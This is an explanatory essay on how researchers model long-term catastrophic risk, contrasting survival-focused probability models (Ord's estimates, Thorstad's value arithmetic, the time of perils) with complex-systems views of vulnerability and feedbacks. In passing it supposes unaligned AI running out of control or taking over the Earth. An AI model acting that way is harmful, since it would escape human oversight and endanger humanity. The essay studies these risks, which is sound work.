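# Survival-Focused and Complex-Systems Approaches to Modelling Long-Term Catastrophic Risk

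## The two approaches and where they came from

Researchers who work on long-term catastrophic risk study events that could kill a large part of humanity, break its institutions beyond repair or end the species, and how to make such events less likely. They model the long term in two main ways. In the survival-focused approach, they estimate how likely humanity is to avoid extinction or a comparable permanent loss, and how much a given action changes that probability. In the complex-systems approach, they model the interactions, feedbacks and history that make a society more or less prone to catastrophe.

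The difference is easiest to see in a single case. A deadly new disease spreads around the world along trade and travel routes. Governments close ports and ground aircraft to slow it. Countries that import their food run short, and because bad weather has already cut harvests, the shortage turns into famine on several continents.

A survival-focused analyst uses this story to estimate one number, the probability that it ends with nobody left or with survivors who can never rebuild. Suppose, using invented figures, that such a pandemic has a 1 in 50 chance of happening this century and, if it happens, a 1 in 200 chance of ending that way. It then adds 1 in 10,000 to existential risk. The analyst can compare that figure with those for asteroids and nuclear war and ask where the next million dollars would do most good.

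A complex-systems analyst instead starts by asking why so many countries depended on food from far away, why nobody had kept stocks, and how closing the ports, a sensible move for each government, became ruinous for all of them together. This analyst is most interested in the 1 in 200, because it depends on the state of the society that the disease hits and not only on the disease. The state of that society changes over the decades, sometimes because people change it on purpose.

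### The basic terms

The field's central term, "existential risk", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. Their bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", so extinction is only one form of existential catastrophe. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, later described them more briefly as risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) uses Ord's wording.

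Global catastrophic risk is a looser term than existential risk. It refers to the risk of a catastrophic loss of life and well-being worldwide, and researchers often set the threshold at the death of 10% or more of humanity. A plague that killed a third of all people but left the rest able to recover would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

Three more terms come from the study of ordinary disasters such as floods and earthquakes. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, carried them over to existential risk in a schematic formula:

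Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an event or process that can directly cause harm. Vulnerability refers to the properties of a system that determine how much damage a given hazard does, and exposure is the contact between the hazard and the system. Gideon Futerman, who studies how solar geoengineering bears on existential risk, explains the terms with a peanut allergy. The peanut is the hazard, the allergy is the vulnerability, and being in the same room as the peanut is the exposure. Nobody measures exposure in units that would allow the product to be calculated, so the formula serves more as a checklist than as a calculation. Unlike a list of hazards, it shows that a small hazard can do enormous harm if the other two factors are large enough, and that people can lower the risk by reducing their exposure even when they cannot remove the hazard.

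Ecologists and systems researchers explain the remaining terms with a standard picture of a ball at the bottom of a valley. The ball's position represents the state of a society. After a light push, the ball rolls a little way up the slope and then back down because of a damping feedback, in which a change in the system's state sets off effects that undo the change. For example, when food runs short, prices rise and farmers plant more. A harder push sends the ball over the ridge and down into another valley, where people may be much worse off. Beyond the ridge the feedback is reinforcing, which means that a change sets off effects that increase it. For example, when one government fears a shortage and bans grain exports, world prices rise, and other governments become afraid and ban exports too.

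The ridge is the tipping point, a threshold beyond which a small change sets off a large, self-sustaining shift that is hard to reverse. The depth of the valley is the system's resilience, its capacity to absorb a shock and reorganise while keeping its basic functions. The push is the hazard. If the valley is shallow, a modest push can move the system over the ridge, so systems researchers spend much of their time studying what made the valley shallow.

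The landscape also shifts as a society develops, and some shifts are irreversible. Bostrom worried that people who had used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals, and then lost their technology in a disaster, might be unable to rebuild it, although their ancestors had developed it with the deposits intact. This is an example of path dependence, in which what can happen next depends on how the present state was reached. The landscape picture is limited because real societies move in thousands of dimensions at once, there are many valleys, and nobody can survey the ridge beforehand.

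Systems researchers also distinguish "complex" systems from "complicated" ones. A jet engine is complicated because it has thousands of parts, but an engineer who knows the parts and how they fit together can predict what it will do. The world food system is complex because its behaviour arises from people who keep adjusting to one another, such as grain traders who act on forecasts.

### Three waves of research

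Both approaches are older than the field. In 1972 the Club of Rome, an association of scientists, economists and officials, published *The Limits to Growth*, which used the first global systems models to follow population, industry, pollution and resources together. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled what became known as nuclear winter, a single chain from nuclear explosions to firestorms to soot in the stratosphere to failed harvests.

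In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) divide what followed, up to 2020, into three waves with different definitions, values and methods. Both place themselves "squarely within the most recent paradigm", which favours systems thinking, so they criticise the earlier waves as participants in the dispute. But they also say that no wave replaced the one before it, that many scholars moved between them, and that the older approach still has valuable things to offer.

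The first wave began with Bostrom's 2002 paper, which drew on two sets of values. One was transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. The other was total utilitarianism, the view that a future with more happy lives in it is better. By these values, the worst wars and plagues so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they left the long-term fate of the species unchanged. Bostrom sorted existential risks by their outcome. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never develops much further. In a "shriek", a technologically advanced civilisation arises but realises only a small part of what was possible. In a "whimper", such a civilisation arises but slowly loses what people value.

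The same paper contains the survival-focused method in its simplest form. The analyst lists the ways to fail, gives each a probability, and subtracts the sum from one. Four disasters at 5% each leave an 80% chance of success. The subtraction is exact only if each figure is the probability that the given disaster is the one that causes the failure, since otherwise overlaps are counted twice. The method also doesn't account for one disaster making another more likely, unless the analyst has already included that in the separate figures. Bostrom also considered indirect evidence, such as the absence of any sign of alien civilisations, and judged overall that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%.

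Beard and Torres call this the "etiological approach", after the medical word for the study of causes. It identifies each risk by its main cause, traces the path from that cause to catastrophe, and looks for a point at which to interrupt it. They object that this succeeds only where the paths are few and simple enough to model. The objection is fair to the method but a little less fair to Bostrom's paper, which includes the systems researchers' ideas, though it doesn't model them. Bostrom noted that travel, food trade and city life make a global pandemic more likely than before, treated runaway warming as a self-reinforcing feedback, and warned that near-term choices could set civilisation on a course it cannot leave.

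The next wave came from effective altruism, a movement that grew up after 2009 and tries to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. Many of its members concluded that most of the people they could help have not been born yet, and that protecting the long-term future therefore comes first, a position known as longtermism. They compared causes by importance, tractability and neglect, and actions by expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Calculating expected value requires a probability for every possible result, even when there is little evidence. This wave therefore produced surveys of experts, deliberately simple "toy" models, and personal best guesses such as the table of risks in Ord's book *The Precipice*. Its funding also led to new research centres. Some of its work looked beyond single hazards. For example, the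 philosopher Nick Beckstead considered both "targeted" strategies and "broad" ones such as better education and better political systems.

The complex-systems approach emerged as people from earth science, disaster studies and public policy joined the field. In 2014 Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh combined existential risk with the idea of planetary boundaries, which are limits on environmental change beyond which conditions may become unsafe for humanity. In 2018 Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge proposed classifying catastrophes by which critical systems fail, how the failure spreads around the world, and why nobody stops it. The lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann complained that the field preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to a discipline, over "unsexy" ones such as soil erosion and water scarcity, which build up slowly and belong to no single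 discipline.

Kuhlemann also held that a catastrophe is bad because it harms the people living through it, whatever happens in the far future. Many researchers in this wave agree, or at least reject maximising future value as their goal. The new models and new values therefore appeared together, often in the same papers.

### A simple and a complex paradigm

Futerman distinguished the two approaches more bluntly in "Beyond Simple Existential Risk", a 2022 talk to effective altruists in Rotterdam. In what Futerman calls the simple paradigm, researchers treat hazards as nearly independent, look for how each would kill everybody, and rank them. In the complex paradigm, there is one overall risk with many contributors, including weaknesses in the systems people rely on, so it makes little sense to ask which existential risk is the biggest.

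Defenders of the simple paradigm can answer that they already allow for indirect causes. Ord uses the concept of an existential risk factor, which *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* explains as something that may pose no existential risk by itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or weakens the response to one. Futerman replied that analysts tend to check only whether something could kill everyone, and then whether it contributes directly to something else that could, although in a densely connected world much of the damage may come through longer causal chains. Direct and indirect risks are also hard to distinguish. If a nuclear war leaves one survivor, who then falls off a cliff, it is unclear whether the war or the cliff was the direct risk. Futerman admitted that the case was absurd, but few disasters would kill the last person outright.

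This is a problem with the habit more than with the concept. The definition of a risk factor allows a chain of five steps, but the analyst can't put a believable number on each step. If five guesses are each too high by a factor of three, their product is too high by a factor of 243.

Futerman did not claim that complexity always adds danger. Solar geoengineering cools the planet by reflecting some sunlight, and a nuclear war could interrupt it. Futerman's research left it unclear whether this combination would be worse than the war alone, and suggested that the geoengineering would more likely soften the war's climatic effects slightly. The two camps also overlap. The fear that an AI system might improve itself past some threshold and run out of control involves a reinforcing feedback and a tipping point, but it is most common among people who otherwise study hazards one at a time.

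Futerman called for pluralism, which meant keeping both paradigms and funding some work that the funder expects to be unproductive. The reasoning came from the philosopher Adrian Currie, who argued that researchers can exploit approaches they know or explore new ones, and that exploring deserves more weight than usual in a field where experiments can't be repeated. Futerman also passed on Anders Sandberg's suggestion that complex methods suit the tightly connected core of the network of risks, while hazard-by-hazard methods suit its sparsely connected edges. Ord, in a friendly reply, wanted to add complexity only where a simple model plainly fails. Pluralism is hard to apply to a fixed budget because the funder has to rank projects by some common measure, and Futerman admitted to having no answer to that problem.

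### Which outcomes matter, and how to model the routes

Much of this dispute conflates the value question of which outcomes are bad enough to organise a field around with the methodological question of how researchers should model the routes to those outcomes.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, show how easily questions of value and of risk modelling merge. In the same chapter, they criticise both the values and the threat-by-threat risk models of what they call the techno-utopian approach, a bundle of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. One of their complaints is that Bostrom's definition puts a fair and sustainable society that lasts a billion years without major technological progress in the same class as extinction by nuclear war. Being in one class does not make two outcomes equally bad, but the complaint is serious, and it is entirely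 about value, so no risk model could settle it. They propose studying extinction and catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society.

Liu and colleagues had in effect done this already. They are "not necessarily averse" to Bostrom's account of the outcomes to avoid, but they object to the narrow range of pathways that other researchers examine. For example, AI-assisted surveillance might stop someone from engineering a pandemic, but it might also strengthen a dictatorship or upset nuclear deterrence by revealing where a rival hides its weapons. An analyst who considered only the pandemic pathway would conclude that surveillance improves safety and would miss the other risks.

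A person who cares only about extinction can therefore still want systems models. In the pandemic case, suppose that once the disease has struck, the chance of extinction is 1 in 20 if most countries hold no food stocks and 1 in 2,000 if they hold plenty. The risk then varies a hundredfold with food storage, so an estimate that ignores storage is a poor estimate of extinction risk. Conversely, someone who cares far more about the deaths in a nuclear winter than about the loss of a distant future can consistently accept Sagan's single causal chain as it stands.

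The answers constrain each other a little. Someone who counts only extinction can ignore every cascade that ends in recovery, and so needs a much narrower systems model than someone who also counts famines and failed states. But if the survivors of a collapse tended to die out over the following centuries, someone who counts only extinction would care about collapse almost as much as extinction.

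## The case for modelling survival

In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much larger than the difference between peace and the less deadly one, although he believed most people would disagree. A war that killed 99% of people today would leave about 80 million survivors, whose descendants could rebuild over some centuries. A war that killed everyone would also prevent every later life. If humanity would otherwise have lasted another million years, with ten billion people born each century, that war would prevent 100 trillion lives, more than ten thousand times the number of people it killed.

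Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" used this kind of arithmetic to argue that total utilitarians who are neutral about risk should put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else. Bostrom later used the name "maxipok" for the rule of thumb that anyone acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Forethought's article *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes this rule but disputes Bostrom's view.

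Maxipok is appealing for a practical reason. Nobody knows what people will want in ten thousand years, but almost anything they might want requires that they exist and still have choices. Someone deciding between a nuclear treaty and a laboratory-safety programme can therefore ask which does more for the chance of having a future at all, without first working out what an ideal future would be. The rule works best if possible futures fall into two clusters, good and ruined, with little in between. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, call this assumption "Dichotomy" and reject it.

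### Ord's estimates

An analyst who follows maxipok needs probabilities, and Ord supplied the best-known set in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord considered the threats one at a time and gave a personal best guess of the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years.

| Threat | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
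| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as lasting dystopia or nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards together | 1 in 10,000 |
| All threats | 1 in 6 |

An analyst who treats the threats as independent can combine such estimates by multiplying the chances of getting through each one, which are 0.9 for AI, about 0.967 for engineered pandemics, and so on. The product is about 0.82, which leaves a risk of about 18%, close to Ord's rounded total. Adding the estimates gives 19%, because the sum counts overlaps between threats more than once.

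Ord's "existential catastrophe" covers extinction, a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and a dystopia it never escapes. People who quote his total risk estimate often leave out the last two. For example, a ministerial speech that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May defines extinction as the complete loss of the species, then gives Ord's 1 in 6 as the probability of extinction.

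Ord asked readers to take the figures as showing the right order of magnitude and wrote that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, an admiring commentary by a researcher who worked with the group Convergence Analysis, found even that too precise for most of the list. Scientists have counted asteroids and have decent models of impacts, but they have nothing comparable for engineered pandemics. The commentary also points out that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" includes. The term might cover only systems that seize power for their own ends, or it might also cover systems that faithfully serve a dictator or upset nuclear deterrence as a side effect. This entry accounts for more than half of the total, so its definition could easily matter more than the entries for nuclear war and climate change combined.

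The two catch-all entries surprised the same commentator. Ord rates unforeseen human-made risks as about 33 times more dangerous than nuclear war. Nobody can support such a figure with much evidence, but leaving the row out would be worse, because it would amount to an estimate of zero.

In February 2024, Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* reviewed the four best-known threats without giving new numbers. Ord judged that climate risk had fallen, partly because emissions were running well below the worst scenario, but that nuclear risk had risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised the chance of war between nuclear powers, and the last arms-control treaty between Russia and the United States was due to lapse in 2026. Work on nuclear peace had also lost its largest funder, the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the field's money. On pandemics, Ord saw progress in faster vaccines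 and better detection, but also weak public spending and the spread of biological know-how. On AI, Ord welcomed the new interest from governments but worried about the race between the largest technology companies. Ord thought none of the estimates had moved far. The review predates most of the recent progress in AI. Ord was somewhat reassured that language models were not agents by nature, but expected that developers might run them as agents, which they now routinely do.

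### An upper limit on natural risk

Ord's low estimate for natural hazards has much better support than his other estimates. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) derived a limit on this risk using only the length of time humans have already survived. Unlike a list of known hazards, the survival record reflects every natural hazard that humans have faced, including those nobody has identified.

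Suppose that natural causes have the same small chance μ of ending humanity in every year. The probability of surviving for at least t years is then

P = e^(−μt)

where e is the constant 2.718…. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If μ were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so so high a rate is almost impossible to square with the record. If μ were 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, which makes that rate unlikely but not absurd. Starting the clock two million years ago, with the genus *Homo*, lowers the one-in-ten limit to 1 in 870,000 per year. That is about 1 in 8,700 per century, a little above Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000.

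A long survival record might reflect luck rather than safety, because only survivors can look back at their record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding a step that early humans had to take before they could study their own past, such as developing language or science. When that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the upper limits on extinction risk rise by less than a factor of two, however slow the rate is. They rise so little because, if extinction had been very likely, the few lineages that produced scientists would mostly have done so early, and their scientists would find a short record, whereas humans find a long one. The limits fail only if science takes around 200,000 years to appear, with almost no variation, which the researchers considered implausible.

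The limit applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. Natural disease is a borderline case, because aircraft now carry it around the world. The record also contains no information about how often civilisations collapse for good, and it is almost useless for new technologies. For the eighty years that humanity has lived with nuclear weapons, the same formula gives a one-in-ten limit of about 3% a year. At that rate humanity would have only about a 5% chance of lasting a century. The natural limit therefore supports Ord's claim that natural risk is low, but his claim that human-made risk is more than a thousand times higher has to rest on other arguments.

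### From risk to value

Estimates for one century do not settle how much it is worth to reduce the risk. For that, the analyst needs a model of the centuries that follow. Let r₁ be the risk rate in the first century, r₂ the rate in the second, and so on. The chance of surviving to the end of century T is the product of the chances of surviving each century on the way:

P(T) = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃) … (1 − r_T)

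With a constant rate r, this becomes (1 − r)^T, which shrinks quickly as T grows. If r is 20% per century, humanity has an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries and about a 1% chance of lasting twenty.

Ord used this product to build what David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, calls the Simple Model. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits it to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and the revised version of that paper, *High risk, low reward*, extends it. The model has three assumptions. Every century that humanity survives has the same value v, the risk rate r never changes, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so that nothing of value follows it. The expected value V of the future, this century included, is then

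V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Multiplying the whole series by (1 − r) moves each term one place along and so removes the first one. Hence (1 − r)V = V − v(1 − r), and rearranging gives

V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later centuries as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr. Getting through is worth v for the century itself plus V for everything afterwards, and v + v(1 − r)/r comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

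fr × v/r = fv

and r has dropped out. With a risk of 20%, a 10% cut adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. With a risk of 2%, the same relative cut adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50v. The gain is again 0.1v. A dangerous world offers more risk to remove and a shorter future to protect, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

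This is a problem for the argument that existential risk is very high and that reducing it therefore has astronomical value. In the Simple Model, even eliminating this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one century. That is a great deal, but an action that reduces the risk by a trillionth is worth only a trillionth of v, and Thorstad notes that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

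Measuring the cut in percentage points makes matters worse for the pessimist, because each point is worth more in a safer world. Taking 0.1 percentage points off a risk of 20% is worth 0.005v, while taking it off a risk of 0.2% is worth 0.5v. Assuming that today's actions reach further ahead doesn't help much either. Removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth N times v. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five-ninths of v, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth only 45v.

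The model also shows that the value of work on one threat depends on the other threats. If engineered pandemics were the only danger, cutting that danger by a fraction f would be worth fv. If Ord's figures held in every century, engineered pandemics would make up about a fifth of the total risk, and the same cut would be worth about a fifth as much, because the people it saved would still be exposed to the other risks. Thorstad's later working paper, *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, makes this criticism of a much-cited estimate of the cost-effectiveness of preventing biological extinction. According to a *Summary* of that paper, this work looks less cost-effective than the best global health charities once the estimate includes the other risks and assumes that the work protects only this century.

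The same paper objects to arguments that begin with a tiny reduction, such as one in a hundred million, in the total risk over all future time. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk would have to be below about two in a million per century. Anyone who claims to have produced such a reduction, while putting this century's risk near 20%, is assuming that risk will fall enormously in later centuries.

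### If later centuries are worth more

Holding v constant is the assumption that a longtermist will want to drop first. Future centuries may contain more people with longer and better lives. Thorstad therefore let the value of the Nth century grow in proportion to N, N² or N³. Cubic growth would fit a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction at a steady speed, since the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. The value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f becomes fv/r with linear growth, fv(2 − r)/r² with quadratic growth and fv(6 − 6r + r²)/r³ with cubic growth. For a 10% cut, in multiples of v, this gives:

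| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth makes reducing risk astronomically valuable, but mainly for people who think the risk is low. Under quadratic growth, someone who puts the risk at 20% should value the reduction about ten thousand times less than someone who puts it at 0.2%.

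Exponential growth would change this. At a risk of 20%, the series has no finite sum once value grows by 25% or more per century, a pace that many economies now exceed in a decade or two. Thorstad replies that such growth can't go on for ever. If world income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. His reply is convincing about the very long run, but less convincing against the possibility of a few centuries of fast growth followed by a high plateau. These formulas don't cover that case, which would multiply the value of all later centuries.

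Most demographers expect the world's population to start falling by about 2100. The philosopher William MacAskill pictured the future population as five million stick figures, each standing for ten billion people. The *Summary* reports that, even with optimistic birth rates, the demographers Geruso and Spears arrive at no more than three stick figures, or 30 billion people. Forecasts of birth rates over many centuries are unreliable, but so is the assumption that people will fill whatever space they have.

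### A time of perils

Changing the risk rate has a larger effect than changing v. Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation becomes able to destroy itself soon after it discovers science, and that it then either learns restraint, in which case the danger passes, or perishes. The time of perils hypothesis applies this idea to humanity. Under this hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if people survive the next few centuries.

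To model this, Thorstad let the risk stay at r for N centuries and then drop for ever to a lower rate, r_L. A future that starts in safety is worth V_safe = v(1 − r_L)/r_L. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) V_safe

The first part covers the dangerous centuries and never exceeds fv. The second part is the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the remaining N − 1 dangerous ones, times the value of the safe future.

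Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the peril and 0.01% per century afterwards, and that an intervention cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The chance of surviving this century rises by 0.02, and the safe future is worth 9,999v. If the peril lasts two centuries, humanity has one more dangerous century to survive, so the part of the cut's value that comes from the safe future is 0.02 × 0.8 × 9,999v, or about 160v. If the peril lasts twenty centuries, the chance of surviving the other nineteen is 0.8¹⁹, about 1.4%, and the whole cut is worth only about 3v. If it lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth 0.1v, as in the Simple Model.

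The later risk matters as much as the length. With a two-century peril, a later risk of 0.1% brings the value down from 160v to 16v, and a later risk of 1% brings it down to 1.6v. (The text of *High risk, low reward* attaches the figure of 160 to a later risk of 0.1%, but this is a slip, as its own table shows.)

Thorstad compares a short period of high risk to a weekend in which someone has a 20% chance of dying each day but will have a long and happy life if they survive. It makes sense for that person to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If the danger lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would do better to enjoy the time they had left.

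If the period of peril is short, pessimism about the present no longer weakens the argument for reducing risk. If the two-century peril carried a risk of only 2% per century, the 10% cut would be worth about 20v instead of 160v. So someone who believes the peril is short can consistently believe that the risk is very high and that reducing it is enormously valuable. This is roughly Ord's position. *The Precipice* describes a future condition of "existential security", in which humanity has reduced the risk and built institutions that keep it low.

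Under the same formula and risks, shortening a twenty-century peril by one century is worth about 29v, nearly ten times as much as the 10% cut in this century's risk. So the most valuable thing to change may be N, the length of the peril. N depends on how people govern technology, cooperate and spend their wealth, which the model takes as given.

### Will the risk fall?

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough or soon enough. To get from 20% to 0.01%, it would have to fall by a factor of 2,000. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and technology will go on improving, so their own reasoning might imply that the risk will rise.

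Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this should happen or how large the effect would be. Suppose, for example, that countries became so united that each acted for all of humanity. India and China each have more than 15% of the world's people, so each would act for less than seven times as many people as it does now. The United States, with about 4%, would act for about 25 times as many. Either increase would be a big improvement but far too small by itself. Governments could also become more patient, for instance by appointing commissioners for future generations, but voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.

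Risk might also fall because richer societies spend more on safety. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model, risk first rises and then falls towards zero as people come to value safety over further consumption. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology, and that it assumes societies spend their resources optimally.

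Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but these make up a tiny part of the total risk Ord estimates. Thorstad asks why an AI that had taken over the Earth, or a group able to infect everyone on it, would spare a colony on Mars. This objection is strongest for deliberate attacks, but a colony with sealed habitats and months of warning would have a good chance against a pathogen that had escaped from a laboratory by accident. Distance would give more protection between star systems, where a warning might arrive years before the danger, but settlement on that scale is many millennia away.

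Thorstad explicitly leaves out one other possibility, that advanced AI might end the peril, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of one body able to manage the risks. This is a large omission, since AI is the biggest risk on Ord's list. The danger from AI may be concentrated in a single transition. If people survived that transition with AI systems that reliably did what they should, those systems could help to detect new pathogens, enforce treaties and stop later AI systems from doing harm. No one yet knows whether such systems can be built, but *High risk, low reward* does not rule out this version of the time of perils hypothesis.

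Defenders of the hypothesis can also argue that permanent high risk is only one guess among several. If natural risk is about 1 in 10,000 per century and total risk is now 1 in 6, the risk per century has already risen more than a thousandfold, mostly within the last hundred years. After such a large recent change, there is no obvious reason to expect the risk to stay at its current level. It might fall, rise further or fluctuate, though this argument doesn't make a quick fall to near zero likely.

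A related reply, based on uncertainty about the true risk rate, is more tempting but less successful. Worlds that survive for many centuries will mostly be those in which the rate was low all along. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 20% per century for ever or 0.01% per century for ever. The average risk is 10% this century, but only about 2% among worlds that survive ten centuries. The expected future is also very long, worth about 5,000v. Yet a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v in either world, so its expected value is still 0.1v. The cut is worth much more only in futures that are dangerous now and safe later.

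The best reply, to my mind's arithmetic at least, needs no confidence in the time of perils at all.

If there is a 1% chance that the perilous period lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.01% per century, and a 99% chance that the Simple Model holds, the 10% cut is worth about 1.7v, seventeen times the Simple Model's figure. If the later risk were one in a million per century, the cut would be worth about 160v. The safest possible futures account for most of the expected value because they last so long, so a critic has to be very sure that they won't happen.

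Thorstad can answer that giving the "safe" future only a 1% chance still removes 99% of its value, and that doubts about ethics or population would remove more. The low risk must also last. If one century in every ten carried a 20% risk, the "safe" future would be worth about 50v instead of 9,999v. On balance, Thorstad has shown that high risk alone does not make reducing it astronomically valuable, but has not shown that a lasting fall in risk is improbable enough to ignore.

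### Ord's defence of simple models

In reply to Futerman's 2022 talk, Ord also argued for starting with a simple model and adding complexity only to fix a glaring fault. Ord said everyone knows that the truth is more complicated than any model, so greater realism alone does not justify a more complex one. The added detail has to improve accuracy enough to make up for making the model harder to use, harder to explain and more likely to overfit (match chance patterns in the data). Where Ord sees no glaring fault in the simple model, Ord is happy to wait for advocates of complex models to point to important results.

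Ord also values simple models because they yield clear results that other people can check. The fv result, for example, surprised many people who had thought about existential risk for years, and anyone who knows school algebra can verify it in a few lines. Ord thinks that complex models tend to improve the intuitions of the people who work with them, but that a colleague may have to spend as long with the model to judge whether those intuitions are right.

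The constant risk rate in the Simple Model was a glaring fault by this standard, and replacing it with two rates raised the value of the same action from 0.1v to as much as 160v. The length of the perilous period is the next candidate for revision, because nothing in the model determines it and changing it from two centuries to twenty centuries lowers the action's value more than fiftyfold.

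## The case for modelling society as a complex system

Ord wanted critics to find a glaring fault in the simple model before adding anything to it. Systems researchers think the fault is its list of threats, because asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war are hazards, and a hazard is only one part of a risk. In Liu, Lauta and Maas's formula, risk also depends on vulnerability and exposure, which an analyst who ranks asteroids against pandemics may never examine closely.

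Ord considers supervolcanoes, which produce the largest and rarest eruptions, as a possible cause of existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp reply that a much smaller eruption could also be catastrophic if it struck where vital infrastructure, such as shipping lanes and undersea cables, is concentrated. The size of the disaster also depends on what people have built nearby and how many others rely on it.

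A list of hazards also separates dangers that would cause harm in the same way. Nuclear war, a large asteroid and a huge volcanic eruption could each fill the upper atmosphere with soot, dust or sulphur, dim the Sun and ruin harvests around the world. Ord's table lists nuclear war and natural hazards in separate rows. Avin and colleagues proposed classifying risks first by the critical system that fails, which would group all three as threats to the food supply.

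Ord does not confuse hazard with risk. His 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war is the chance of a war that ruins humanity's long-term prospects, which is far lower than the chance of a war, so it already includes a judgement about vulnerability. But that judgement is hidden inside each hazard's row, and fragility has no row of its own, so readers cannot see what would happen if it changed. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten unrelated hazards each have a 10% chance of striking this century, and that each strike has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming an existential catastrophe in a fragile society and a 1 in 100 chance in a sturdy one. The total risk is then nearly 10% in the fragile society and 1% in the sturdy one. Removing one hazard from the fragile society lowers its risk by about one percentage point, while making that society sturdy lowers it by more than eight.

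Cremer and Kemp conclude that "is this an existential risk?" is a naive question to ask about climate change or anything else. They would ask how much a process adds to the overall likelihood of extinction, and by which plausible pathways, given the world's structure and weaknesses. This question is still about extinction, so a survival-focused analyst could adopt it without changing any values. They also complain that searching for a single hazard that could kill everyone favours speculation. In their view, AI gets ranked above climate change because nobody can rule out a mechanism about which there is little evidence. They wrote this in 2021, about systems that nobody had yet built. AI has since advanced enough to weaken the example, though the general complaint still holds for other technologies.

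### Hazards from inside the system

In 2025 a group of systems researchers made this case more fully. They start from the "global system", their term for the worldwide web of economic, political and cultural relations, the people in it and the materials that move through it. Almost every route to global catastrophe runs through this system, so, like Futerman, they treat the risk as a single total. They divide the contributions to it into hazards, amplification, vulnerability and latent risk.

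Unlike asteroids, most of the hazards that worry researchers come from people within the system. Only nine states own nuclear weapons, a handful of companies lead AI development, and the products of 78 companies and state producers account for more than 70% of all the carbon dioxide that people have emitted. The researchers hold these actors responsible, but add that each works under conditions that reward making the hazard. An oil company keeps the profit on a barrel but bears a minute share of the harm from the warming it causes. If it stops drilling, a competitor may take its place. In a complex system, competition selects among the parts, such as firms and governments, so behaviour that helps a part spreads even if it harms the whole.

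Arrangements of this kind also resist change. Fossil fuel companies spent decades misleading the public about climate change, and governments still give them subsidies and tax breaks that make cleaner energy less competitive. Both are damping feedbacks, which here keep the system in a harmful state.

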